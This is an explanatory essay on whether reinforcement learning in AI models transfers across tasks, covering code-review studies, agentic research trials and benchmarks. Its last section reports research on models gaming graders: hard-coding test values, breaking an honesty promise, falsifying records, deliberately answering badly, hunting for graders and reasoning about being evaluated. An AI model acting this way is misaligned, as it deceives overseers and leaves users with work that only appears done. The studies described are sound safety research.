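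Automated review may not make developers' review workload easier to manage. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey at a large multinational company, where developers who used AI review didn't find it easier to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews. This is only a correlation, and developers may turn to AI review because they are already struggling. Developers at the company also worried about relying on AI review too much.

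The extra code at He's company didn't cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both are weak measures of quality because they miss code that works but is hard to maintain. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, but it is also hard to interpret when reviewers look less closely.

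The gap between new and old code is the clearest sign that training may transfer poorly. At one company, AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Agents may do worse in old code because it is less like their training tasks. But old code also tends to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, and the company's newer repositories used more modern technology. A developer could help separate these causes by giving the agent the missing history and measuring how much it improves.

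### From more code to more software

More pull requests help customers only if they lead to better or more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

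| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They model each stage's output as a combination of the previous stage's output and further human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other.

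A simplified version with a single stage shows what this implies. Suppose code X and human effort H both start at 1 and have equal weight:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is the amount of finished software, and the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If AI raises the amount of code, X, to 2.8 while human effort, H, stays at 1, Y rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise Y to no more than 1.26. Raising X to 2.8 and also doubling human effort would raise Y to about 2.3. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, and the paper's model has several stages.

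On this account, releases could rise by only 30% even if the agents' code were as good as a person's. But Demirer and colleagues inferred the elasticity from the same decline in gains that it is meant to explain. The numbers could look the same if agents produced a lot of code that wasn't worth releasing or that took a long time to correct. Releases also differ in size. A team that publishes monthly updates may put three times as many improvements into each one without changing the count.

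The researchers also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. This could mean the additional apps were poor, or that customers hadn't found them. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, which doesn't have to attract an audience.

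Neither this study nor the one at He's company gives a figure that can be compared directly with a benchmark score. If a company hired more reviewers, for example, it could put out more releases without any improvement in the model.

### Research without a grader

Review queues and slow adoption matter less when a researcher gives an agent a whole project and judges the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built to handle. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

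Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The agents read the literature, repaired broken software environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the engineering. The agents did better than most of the researchers' collaborators had predicted. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about errors expected the agents to hit some they couldn't resolve.

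Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents came up with sensible ideas, often similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after small or badly designed experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few ways of detecting unusual data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method would help, which the paper's reviewer called "a huge leap".

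The agents also got feedback from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Repeated checking led to steady progress in Greenblatt's software projects but not here, perhaps because a failed test usually points to something specific to fix, whereas a reviewer's objection may require a new experiment or a different idea.

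The high standard explains part of the result, since most human researchers would also struggle to write a NeurIPS paper in six days. Kirgis and colleagues didn't give a person the same question and deadline for comparison. But lack of time and money doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. Missing context is also a less likely explanation than it would be in an ordinary company, because the agents could read the published literature and run their own experiments.

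The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. Still, both reviewers were confident in their scores, and the papers broke the conference's page limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, produced nearly all the same failures. The study covered only two questions, so it can't show how often agents fail at research, but it is good evidence that an agent can be good at the engineering without being good at deciding what to study.

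OpenAI reports more success with narrower assignments. In September 2026, it announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Gear Live (2026), humans intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

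That figure covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded at 70 of 100 tasks and needed help with more than half of those, they completed fewer than 35 alone. A benchmark that gives the agent no help would measure something close to that lower number, while a researcher who doesn't mind answering occasional questions would care more about the 70.

Researchers may also intervene when the agent hasn't made a mistake, for example to supply a fact that only the team knew or to change the goal after seeing an early result. OpenAI would need to record the reason for each intervention to estimate how many reflect poor transfer. It acknowledges that its measures of research activity are hard to interpret, and expects overall progress to be slower than one might infer from them.

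### Paid freelance and professional work

Most of this evidence comes from software and AI research, which developers know well and train on heavily. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*), including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Scale AI, which created the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, says a typical project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200.

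Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In results from July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate at 16.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

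Slow adoption and review queues can't explain these low scores, because the evaluators judged the work directly. Missing context should also matter less than in an office, since a freelancer normally starts from a written brief. The standard is demanding, though. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes it as work that a paying client would accept, but matching the professional's version could be harder. For example, a client might accept a logo slightly worse than the professional's if it cost almost nothing, but the agent would get no credit for it.

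The low scores therefore suggest that the models lack some of the abilities the projects require. The scores don't show whether RL on other tasks failed to transfer, because there are no scores from before RL to compare them with. A model may be bad at animation because its coding skills don't help with it, or because it can't see clearly what is wrong with a moving picture. More RL environments for office software might not fix the second problem.

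Models do better on professional tasks with checkable results. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests them on 122 long tasks from 55 branches of industry. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each, and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. Gemini passed only four more tasks than Astra, so a different selection of tasks could easily change the ranking.

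Lee's argument about simulation would predict that checkable work is easier, but comparing 45.9% with Fable's 16.1% doesn't show by how much, because the models are newer, the tasks differ and the two benchmarks define success differently. A better comparison would give the same agent pairs of tasks that come from the same profession and take a person equally long, with only one task in each pair having a checkable result.

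Gemini's average score on *Agents' Last Exam* is 77.4%, much higher than its pass rate. The score probably gives partial credit, which would mean the model often does most of a job but gets something wrong. The value of such work depends on how easily a person can find the mistake. An accountant can quickly correct a total they know is wrong, but may have to check the whole spreadsheet if they know only that it probably contains a mistake.

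A high rating on professional tasks also may not show how a model compares with people. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of work from many occupations, and the research firm Artificial Analysis runs a version that ranks models against each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) gives Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on this version, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. The ratings use chess's Elo system, in which a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Evaluators should therefore prefer Opus 5's work to Fable 5's about two-thirds of the time, but both models' work could still be better or worse than a professional's.

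## Are frontier models generalising, or are developers training on more tasks?

When a new model is better at accounting than the last one, its developer may have trained it on accounting, or the improvement may have come from training on other work. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because developers of closed models keep what they train on secret.

The developer could find out by training a second copy on the same mix without the accounting environments. Suppose RL on the full mix raises the model's accounting score from 40% to 70%, while the second copy reaches 58%. Then

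share due to transfer = (58 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 60%

The other 40% of the gain depended on the accounting environments. But a second full-scale run would be expensive, and developers of frontier models rarely publish comparisons like this. People debating the question therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as which scores rise together and what developers spend money on.

### Two explanations for the same scores

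Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

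Scores rise on all kinds of benchmarks in both worlds. In the deep world, models should also improve at jobs that no developer has thought of training them for. In the contingent world, models should be strongest at the skills their developers spend the most on, and should barely improve at skills that no customer pays for.

The two sides disagree mainly about how large L is in the simple model of smoothing. L is very large in the deep world and close to zero in the contingent one, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

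### Sutskever's two students

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed and found it confusing. He described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points it out, the model brings back the first.

Sutskever's preferred explanation has two parts. The first is that researchers inadvertently design RL training around tests. In pretraining, developers didn't have to choose their data because they used all the text they could get. In RL they do have to choose, and he hears that every company has teams producing new environments. Researchers want good test results when they release a model, so they ask what training would help with the tests. The second part is that models generalise poorly. The explanation needs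 both parts, because if skills spread widely, environments inspired by a coding test would also make a model much better at ordinary programming.

Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says developers train models like the first student, by collecting every competition problem they can find and generating variations.

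The analogy helps explain why a high score can be misleading, but it doesn't show that practice makes a model narrower. We expect more from the second student because doing well after 100 hours suggests talent. The first student's extra 9,900 hours may have done no harm and may even have helped a little with other programming.

Sutskever also claims that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may partly explain this, since our ancestors needed good vision, but it can't have prepared people specifically for mathematics or programming. People learn these reliably too, so he suspects that they simply have a better way of learning.

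That may be right, but it doesn't show how much RL transfers. If a person carried over 80% of a new skill to unfamiliar work and a model carried over 40%, the model would be much worse at generalising, but its developer would still get a lot of improvement without building more environments. Sutskever offers no measurements. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is pursuing a different approach, which gives him a commercial interest in the current one having weaknesses.

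### Why do developers keep buying environments?

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treats developers' spending as evidence that transfer is weak. Developers pay for environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that most of this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, and infers that developers expect models to keep generalising poorly. Some people reply that developers only need RL to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn better. Patel answers that such a researcher wouldn't need to be good at making a consultant's PowerPoint slides.

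Patel also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who sees a return to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' reasoning directly into software. Developers now pay specialists for worked examples and train models on them. Millidge sees the need for so much of this work as a reason to expect slightly slower progress towards human-level AI.

Developers can afford to train on very many tasks. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that an AI company could reasonably spend a twentieth of its budget on environments, which could easily come to $1 billion. That would pay for a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000.

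But this spending shows only that transfer is incomplete. Suppose training on other tasks has already brought a model to 80% on spreadsheet work, and $10 million worth of spreadsheet environments would bring it to 90%. A company with millions of paying users would probably buy them, even though most of the model's spreadsheet ability came from transfer. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once during training instead of separately for each customer. But he argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

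Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks. An employer values human workers because it doesn't have to build a training programme for each of these tasks.

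This is a better argument than the one about spending, because no developer will build an environment for every laboratory's slides. But it assumes that a model can't learn the task from written instructions and a few labelled examples in its context. Patel says models currently have no robust and efficient way to learn such skills, but he doesn't test a model on the slides.

### Work that leaves no record

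Tom Reed (2026) argues instead, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, that the data needed to train models for most work doesn't exist. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed disputes the idea that AI systems could automate AI research inside a data centre and then quickly become superhuman at everything else.

He starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, where each engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix one failure observed in a frontier model. If RL generalised much better than this suggests, he would expect AI companies to have shown it by now.

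Reed thinks programming is unusual because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice. He compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Learning far more from each example wouldn't help a model if there were no relevant examples.

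Lee argued that people are hard to simulate. Reed goes further, suspecting that even a perfectly intelligent simulator couldn't produce some of the missing data, because it depends on customers' preferences that nobody knows until the customers choose. To get that data, a developer would have to deploy the model and observe the results.

Reed warns that his claims are "bombastic", and some are too strong. Contracts, court judgments and scientific papers are also products of the work itself, although they leave out most of the steps. A human newcomer doesn't know what customers will choose either, but can still be useful while finding out. The lack of data is therefore a better argument against models suddenly becoming superhuman in every field than against models gradually becoming useful in those fields.

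Reed also reports that Patel pressed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on this subject. Amodei replied by comparing today's RL with pretraining at the time of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Models that had learned to predict a broad range of web text were good at many language tasks that had previously required specialised systems. By this analogy, RL will generalise once the range of environments is broad enough. Mechanize appears to agree, even though its engineers fix failures one at a time. Reed finds the analogy weak. The small experiments with one to five environments can't settle the question, because Amodei's claim is about training on a much broader range.

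### Scores that rise together

If training on one kind of work helps with others, a model that does well on one benchmark should also do well on different ones. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark was therefore typically almost as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark in another category as to its rank on one in the same category.

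But correlations like these can arise without any transfer. For example, if a developer adds more training in both law and chemistry each year, three models released a year apart might score 20%, 40% and 60% in law and 10%, 30% and 50% in chemistry, even if training on law never helps with chemistry. The rank correlation would be 1. Epoch AI acknowledges that wide gaps between release dates raise its correlations, and some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common.

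Epoch AI's deep-or-contingent analysis also looked for patterns that a single ability can't explain. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component, the "general capability" in the title, gave every benchmark a positive weight and explained about half of the variation.

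The second component separated models that were good at operating computers from models that were better at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as mild evidence for the contingent world.

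The evidence is mild partly because the second component was only borderline significant. Relative strengths also don't show how much transfer occurred. Training on code could have improved Claude's mathematics considerably and still left it behind a rival trained directly on mathematics. The number of components also varies between studies. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, earlier studies of language models found one factor or three, mainly because the models keep changing and the benchmark sets aren't diverse enough.

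METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, models' horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled more slowly, about every 20 months.

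Individual horizons are uncertain. METR (2026), for example, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A gap of 40 to 100 times is still too large to dismiss as ordinary error, although METR had to make more assumptions for computer use than for software.

The similar growth rates fit the deep world, in which one improving ability lifts every field, but the large differences in level are harder to explain that way. Some of the gap in computer use may come from a narrow weakness in clicking accurately. One benchmark's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures they examined, so a model might have understood the task but clicked in the wrong place.

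Parallel growth also fits the contingent world, because developers could have been training models in all of these fields at once. METR notes that running and grading a benchmark usually costs little, which makes its tasks "easy to improve on via RL". Researchers may also create benchmarks more often in fields where they expect progress soon. The self-driving result shows that steady exponential growth doesn't require transfer from other work, since Tesla trains its self-driving system specifically to drive.

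METR's benchmarks also cover little of the work people do. They hardly test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. If models improved at management as quickly as at coding, without being trained in any management environments, that would be much better evidence of transfer than another rise in mathematics scores.

### Games the model hasn't seen

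A more direct test is to give a model tasks that its developer couldn't have included in training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark in September, using the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model select notes to carry forward. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down how each game worked as a set of logical rules, using shorthand it had invented.

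Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also gives its score in this harness with reasoning turned off:

| Harness | Reasoning setting | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% |
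| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% |

The weights are the same in all three rows, so training can't explain the differences between them. A person whose only memory of the game was written notes would probably do worse too. OpenAI may also have trained Astra with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, in which case the Standard harness would be less like its training. A customer who uses OpenAI's own tools might see performance closer to the higher scores. But the Standard harness is better for comparing models, and TNW warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness.

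Other models' scores also depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed its conversations. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Nobody has verified this claim. If it is correct, models could already learn these games before Astra, and the official scores partly measured how well models coped with limited memory.

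The rise to 62.7% is still the best single piece of evidence that frontier models can handle something new. In its announcement, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra a "step change" in solving novel environments and how efficiently it learns them.

But it doesn't show whether the skill came from transfer. Astra hadn't seen these particular games, but it may have been trained on games of the same kind. OpenAI's researchers were studying the benchmark by July, and a developer could generate thousands of small games with hidden rules. Skills transfer almost completely to new instances of a trained task, so Astra's score would be much less surprising if OpenAI had trained it on such games. The public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

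A model can do well on one family of puzzles by training on them, without having any broad ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters. Cognizant, an IT services company, trained it from scratch, without internet text, on puzzles from the first ARC benchmark and altered versions of them. After about four hours of training and testing on one chip, it had solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each. Each puzzle has a different rule, but the format is always the same. The model scored only about 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, so its success didn't carry over far even to the next version of the benchmark.

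Astra's result would still matter if OpenAI had trained it on similar games, because the model had to learn each new game's rules while playing, without any change to its weights. If training on games made it better at working out unfamiliar systems, that skill could help with a company's undocumented software or with Patel's slides. Games make this kind of learning easier because they respond to every move immediately and have a definite end. Patel's slides give no feedback, and a customer may take months to react. A good follow-up would test Astra on an unfamiliar business system with slow and incomplete feedback, and compare it with an earlier model in the same harness.

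### Taste, budgets and better environments

Greenblatt takes a middle position in his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, because he thinks some skills transfer much better than others. He is most pessimistic about taste, the ability to make good decisions when the right one isn't obvious. He thinks taste currently transfers poorly between fields, and that a model gets it either from pretraining or from RL in the field itself. A model that had learned which software designs are easy to maintain might still be bad at choosing which experiment to run.

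In fields with little RL, taste would then improve only as fast as pretraining does, and Greenblatt estimates that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If a model's taste would reach a useful standard in two years at the overall rate, it would take four to six years at the pretraining rate.

Greenblatt is more optimistic about large budgets. An agent at work might spend thousands of dollars on a project, but a developer can't afford that for every attempt in training. Kirgis's research agents each had $3,000 for calls to the model. Giving the same amount to each of the 100 million attempts in Beam's RL run would cost $300 billion. Greenblatt thinks transfer from small budgets to large ones "might not be that hard". Developers can also let a model in training control resources that cost many times more than the attempt itself.

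Greenblatt noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 spent too little and its successor, Opus 4.6, tended to spend too much. This suggests that developers can quickly change how much a model spends, but not that the model will spend well. Greenblatt thinks using expensive resources well ultimately requires taste. For now, he often compensates for his agents' poor judgement by having them do a project much more thoroughly, which produces more low-value work but still gets some projects finished.

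These are impressions from his own projects, and he offers most of them as guesses. But they fit the performance of Kirgis's agents, which handled the engineering well but were poor at deciding what to study. They also suggest that a single rate of transfer would hide important differences, since a longer budget and a new field might require very different amounts of extra training.

In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also responded to people who argued that developers had so far used poor environments, and that models would improve suddenly once they trained on good ones. He wrote that better environments had probably driven much of the recent progress already, so further improvements would help to maintain the trend, and progress would slow without them.

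He applied similar reasoning to AI systems that build environments. He expects their effect to be gradual, because they will be able to help people build environments before they can do it alone. He allowed for exceptions, counting perhaps two breakthroughs in the past 20 years that clearly broke the trend in AI. The attribution problem affects this argument too. If skills barely transfer, a better environment improves only one kind of work, and a jump across all fields would require many good environments at once. If skills transfer widely, one new kind of environment could have a much larger effect.

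By April 2026, models had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and he had raised his opinion of how well RL works. He put the probability of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. His reasons included stronger recent models, better harnesses for large tasks and larger training runs he expected during 2026. He didn't attribute the change to a sudden improvement in environments, so his earlier argument may still be right. However, his forecast from the trend was too low.

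### How soon could AI do work that is hard to grade?

Suppose the retailer wants a model to redesign its discount system in a way the payments team will accept. If transfer is strong, better coding and mathematics should eventually improve this work too, even without a grader for it. METR's figures show how much the wait depends on how fast the model's horizon on such work grows. If that horizon is 1,000 times shorter than on coding, it needs about ten doublings to reach coding's present level. That takes a little over three years at one doubling every four months, but almost 17 years at the self-driving rate of one every 20 months. METR warns that it has data on few fields with short horizons, so nobody knows which rate is more likely.

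If transfer is weak, the retailer has to wait until someone finds a way to train models on redesigns. Epoch AI expects models to keep improving quite generally even in the contingent world, as long as developers can pay for the necessary data and computing power. But extra spending helps less when work has no reliable grader. Developers would probably keep training models on work that is profitable and easy to check, and the redesign could remain difficult long after models had mastered bookkeeping.

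Patel expects the main change to come from *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. In December 2025, he thought developers would probably release an early version within a year, but that models might take another five to ten years to learn as well as a person does. Models could then improve quickly at hard-to-grade work, because copies working for different companies could pool what they learned. Until then, the retailer would have to explain its systems and preferences again for each project.

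Reed thinks the pace depends on how soon companies start using models and share the results. An AI developer couldn't, by itself, produce a payments company's records of which designs its staff accepted and how those designs later performed. Faster AI research would help less, because it wouldn't shorten the year it can take to find out whether a design works.

Greenblatt also forecasts a delay between AI research and other work, but a shorter one than Reed's argument might suggest. He asks when an organisation would do better to dismiss all its human staff in a field than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median date is early 2031 for AI research and late 2034 for a much wider range of activities, including manufacturing, energy research and military strategy. He cautions that the difference between two such medians overstates the typical delay, because each forecast includes some chance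 that progress takes far longer.

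## Do habits learned in training, such as gaming the grader, carry over into use?

RL teaches a model habits as well as skills, and stronger transfer of a bad habit is worse for the customer. For example, a model might learn in training to hard-code the values that weak tests expect. When the retailer's engineer asks for help with the discount bug, it might then hard-code the totals that her tests check instead of fixing the bug.

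The model could have learned a general habit of hard-coding the expected values, or a conditional habit of doing so only when the situation looks like training. Every RL task has a grader, so both habits earn the same reward, and the developer can't tell them apart from the training scores. Suppose the model hard-codes values in 20% of its training tasks. With the general habit, it would do the same in about 20% of similar customer requests, but with the conditional habit it would do so in only 1% if 5% of those requests look like training.

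A model can carry a skill from training into use without the habit it learned alongside it. Tracing a fault helps with any bug, but searching for a hidden grader helps only when there is one. RL on graded tasks alone gives a model no reason to stop searching. Other training can give it one, for example by having people rate the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. The model could then learn to behave differently in graded tasks and ordinary conversations, if it can tell them apart. Federico Cassano of Cursor says the company's model sometimes can.

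Habits also differ in how flexible they are. Composer's deliberately broken tool calls may have been a fixed response to tasks it was likely to fail. A model could instead infer what a particular grader rewards and change its behaviour to match. This would be more worrying, because the model could satisfy graders in ways its developers had never seen in training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

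In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether models adapt in this way. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to make the grader and the developers disagree.

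They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what graders and users prefer but not how AI models behave, so the model couldn't simply imitate them. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

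gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

Here f is a feature such as double quotation marks, and R is the share of answers that have it. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The comparison needs both the grader's and the user's preferences because a model that learned only that graders like double quotes might reasonably infer that users like them too.

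Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer. To check their method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

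They then applied it to snapshots from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as RL went on. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
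|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion. Both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent, which probably reduced promise-breaking overall, so the gap between the two copies is more informative than either copy's rate alone.

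This is good evidence that RL can make a model adapt to its grader, but customers never used these snapshots. The increase also varied between tests, and the researchers can't rule out that other differences between the documents affected the results. They limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. They think a model might respond to signs of user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its RL environments.

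### Does cheating on tests lead to other misbehaviour?

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Training it to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. This training seems to have strengthened a broader tendency to do what the grader wants.

Højmark and colleagues, citing Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production RL environments, raise the concern that training on overt reward hacking can increase misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. One partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that the hack is acceptable, so training is less likely to teach it to earn rewards by ignoring instructions. But training this way can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

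OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on the o3 snapshots and found no misbehaviour. The results don't necessarily conflict, because o3 rarely succeeded at reward hacking during the part of the run that OpenAI studied. Training may have made it focus more on its grader without giving it much practice at cheating.

### Thinking about the grader

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, changed over the same RL run. The term *metagaming* comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation in the prompt. For instance, a model given an impossible coding task might reason about whether hidden tests will detect its shortcut.

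A judging model that read the chains of thought flagged metagaming more often as RL progressed, both in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and in difficult engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the trained model wrote that it might be in such a test in 20.6% of attempts, up from 2%, although the RL run had included no alignment environments. It also searched its files for a grader more often.

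Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. As training went on, the model became much more likely to reason about being evaluated when the prompt said that a high score would block its release, but there was no such increase when the prompt said that a low score would block it. A fixed verbal habit would probably have appeared under both incentives.

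Later training, which included safety training, had very different effects on the three tests in the table, which compares the late snapshot with the released o3. The first test requires the model to admit that it couldn't complete an impossible coding task. The second puts it under pressure to falsify records, and the third gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose.

| Test | Metagaming, late snapshot | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late snapshot | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
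|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Answering badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The apparent success in the second row is uncertain because OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Models can apparently think about being graded without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during RL and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled attempts, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

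The definition of metagaming is also hard to apply, because what counts as "the situation in the prompt" depends on what the prompt's author had in mind. If the retailer's engineer asks for a fix that will be reviewed tonight, she probably wants the model to think about what the reviewer will check, but a monitor could flag this ordinary care as metagaming. OpenAI says metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and in one of its tests, metagaming increased during RL with no net change in misbehaviour. So the o3 figures show that the model thought more about grading, but not that it cheated more.

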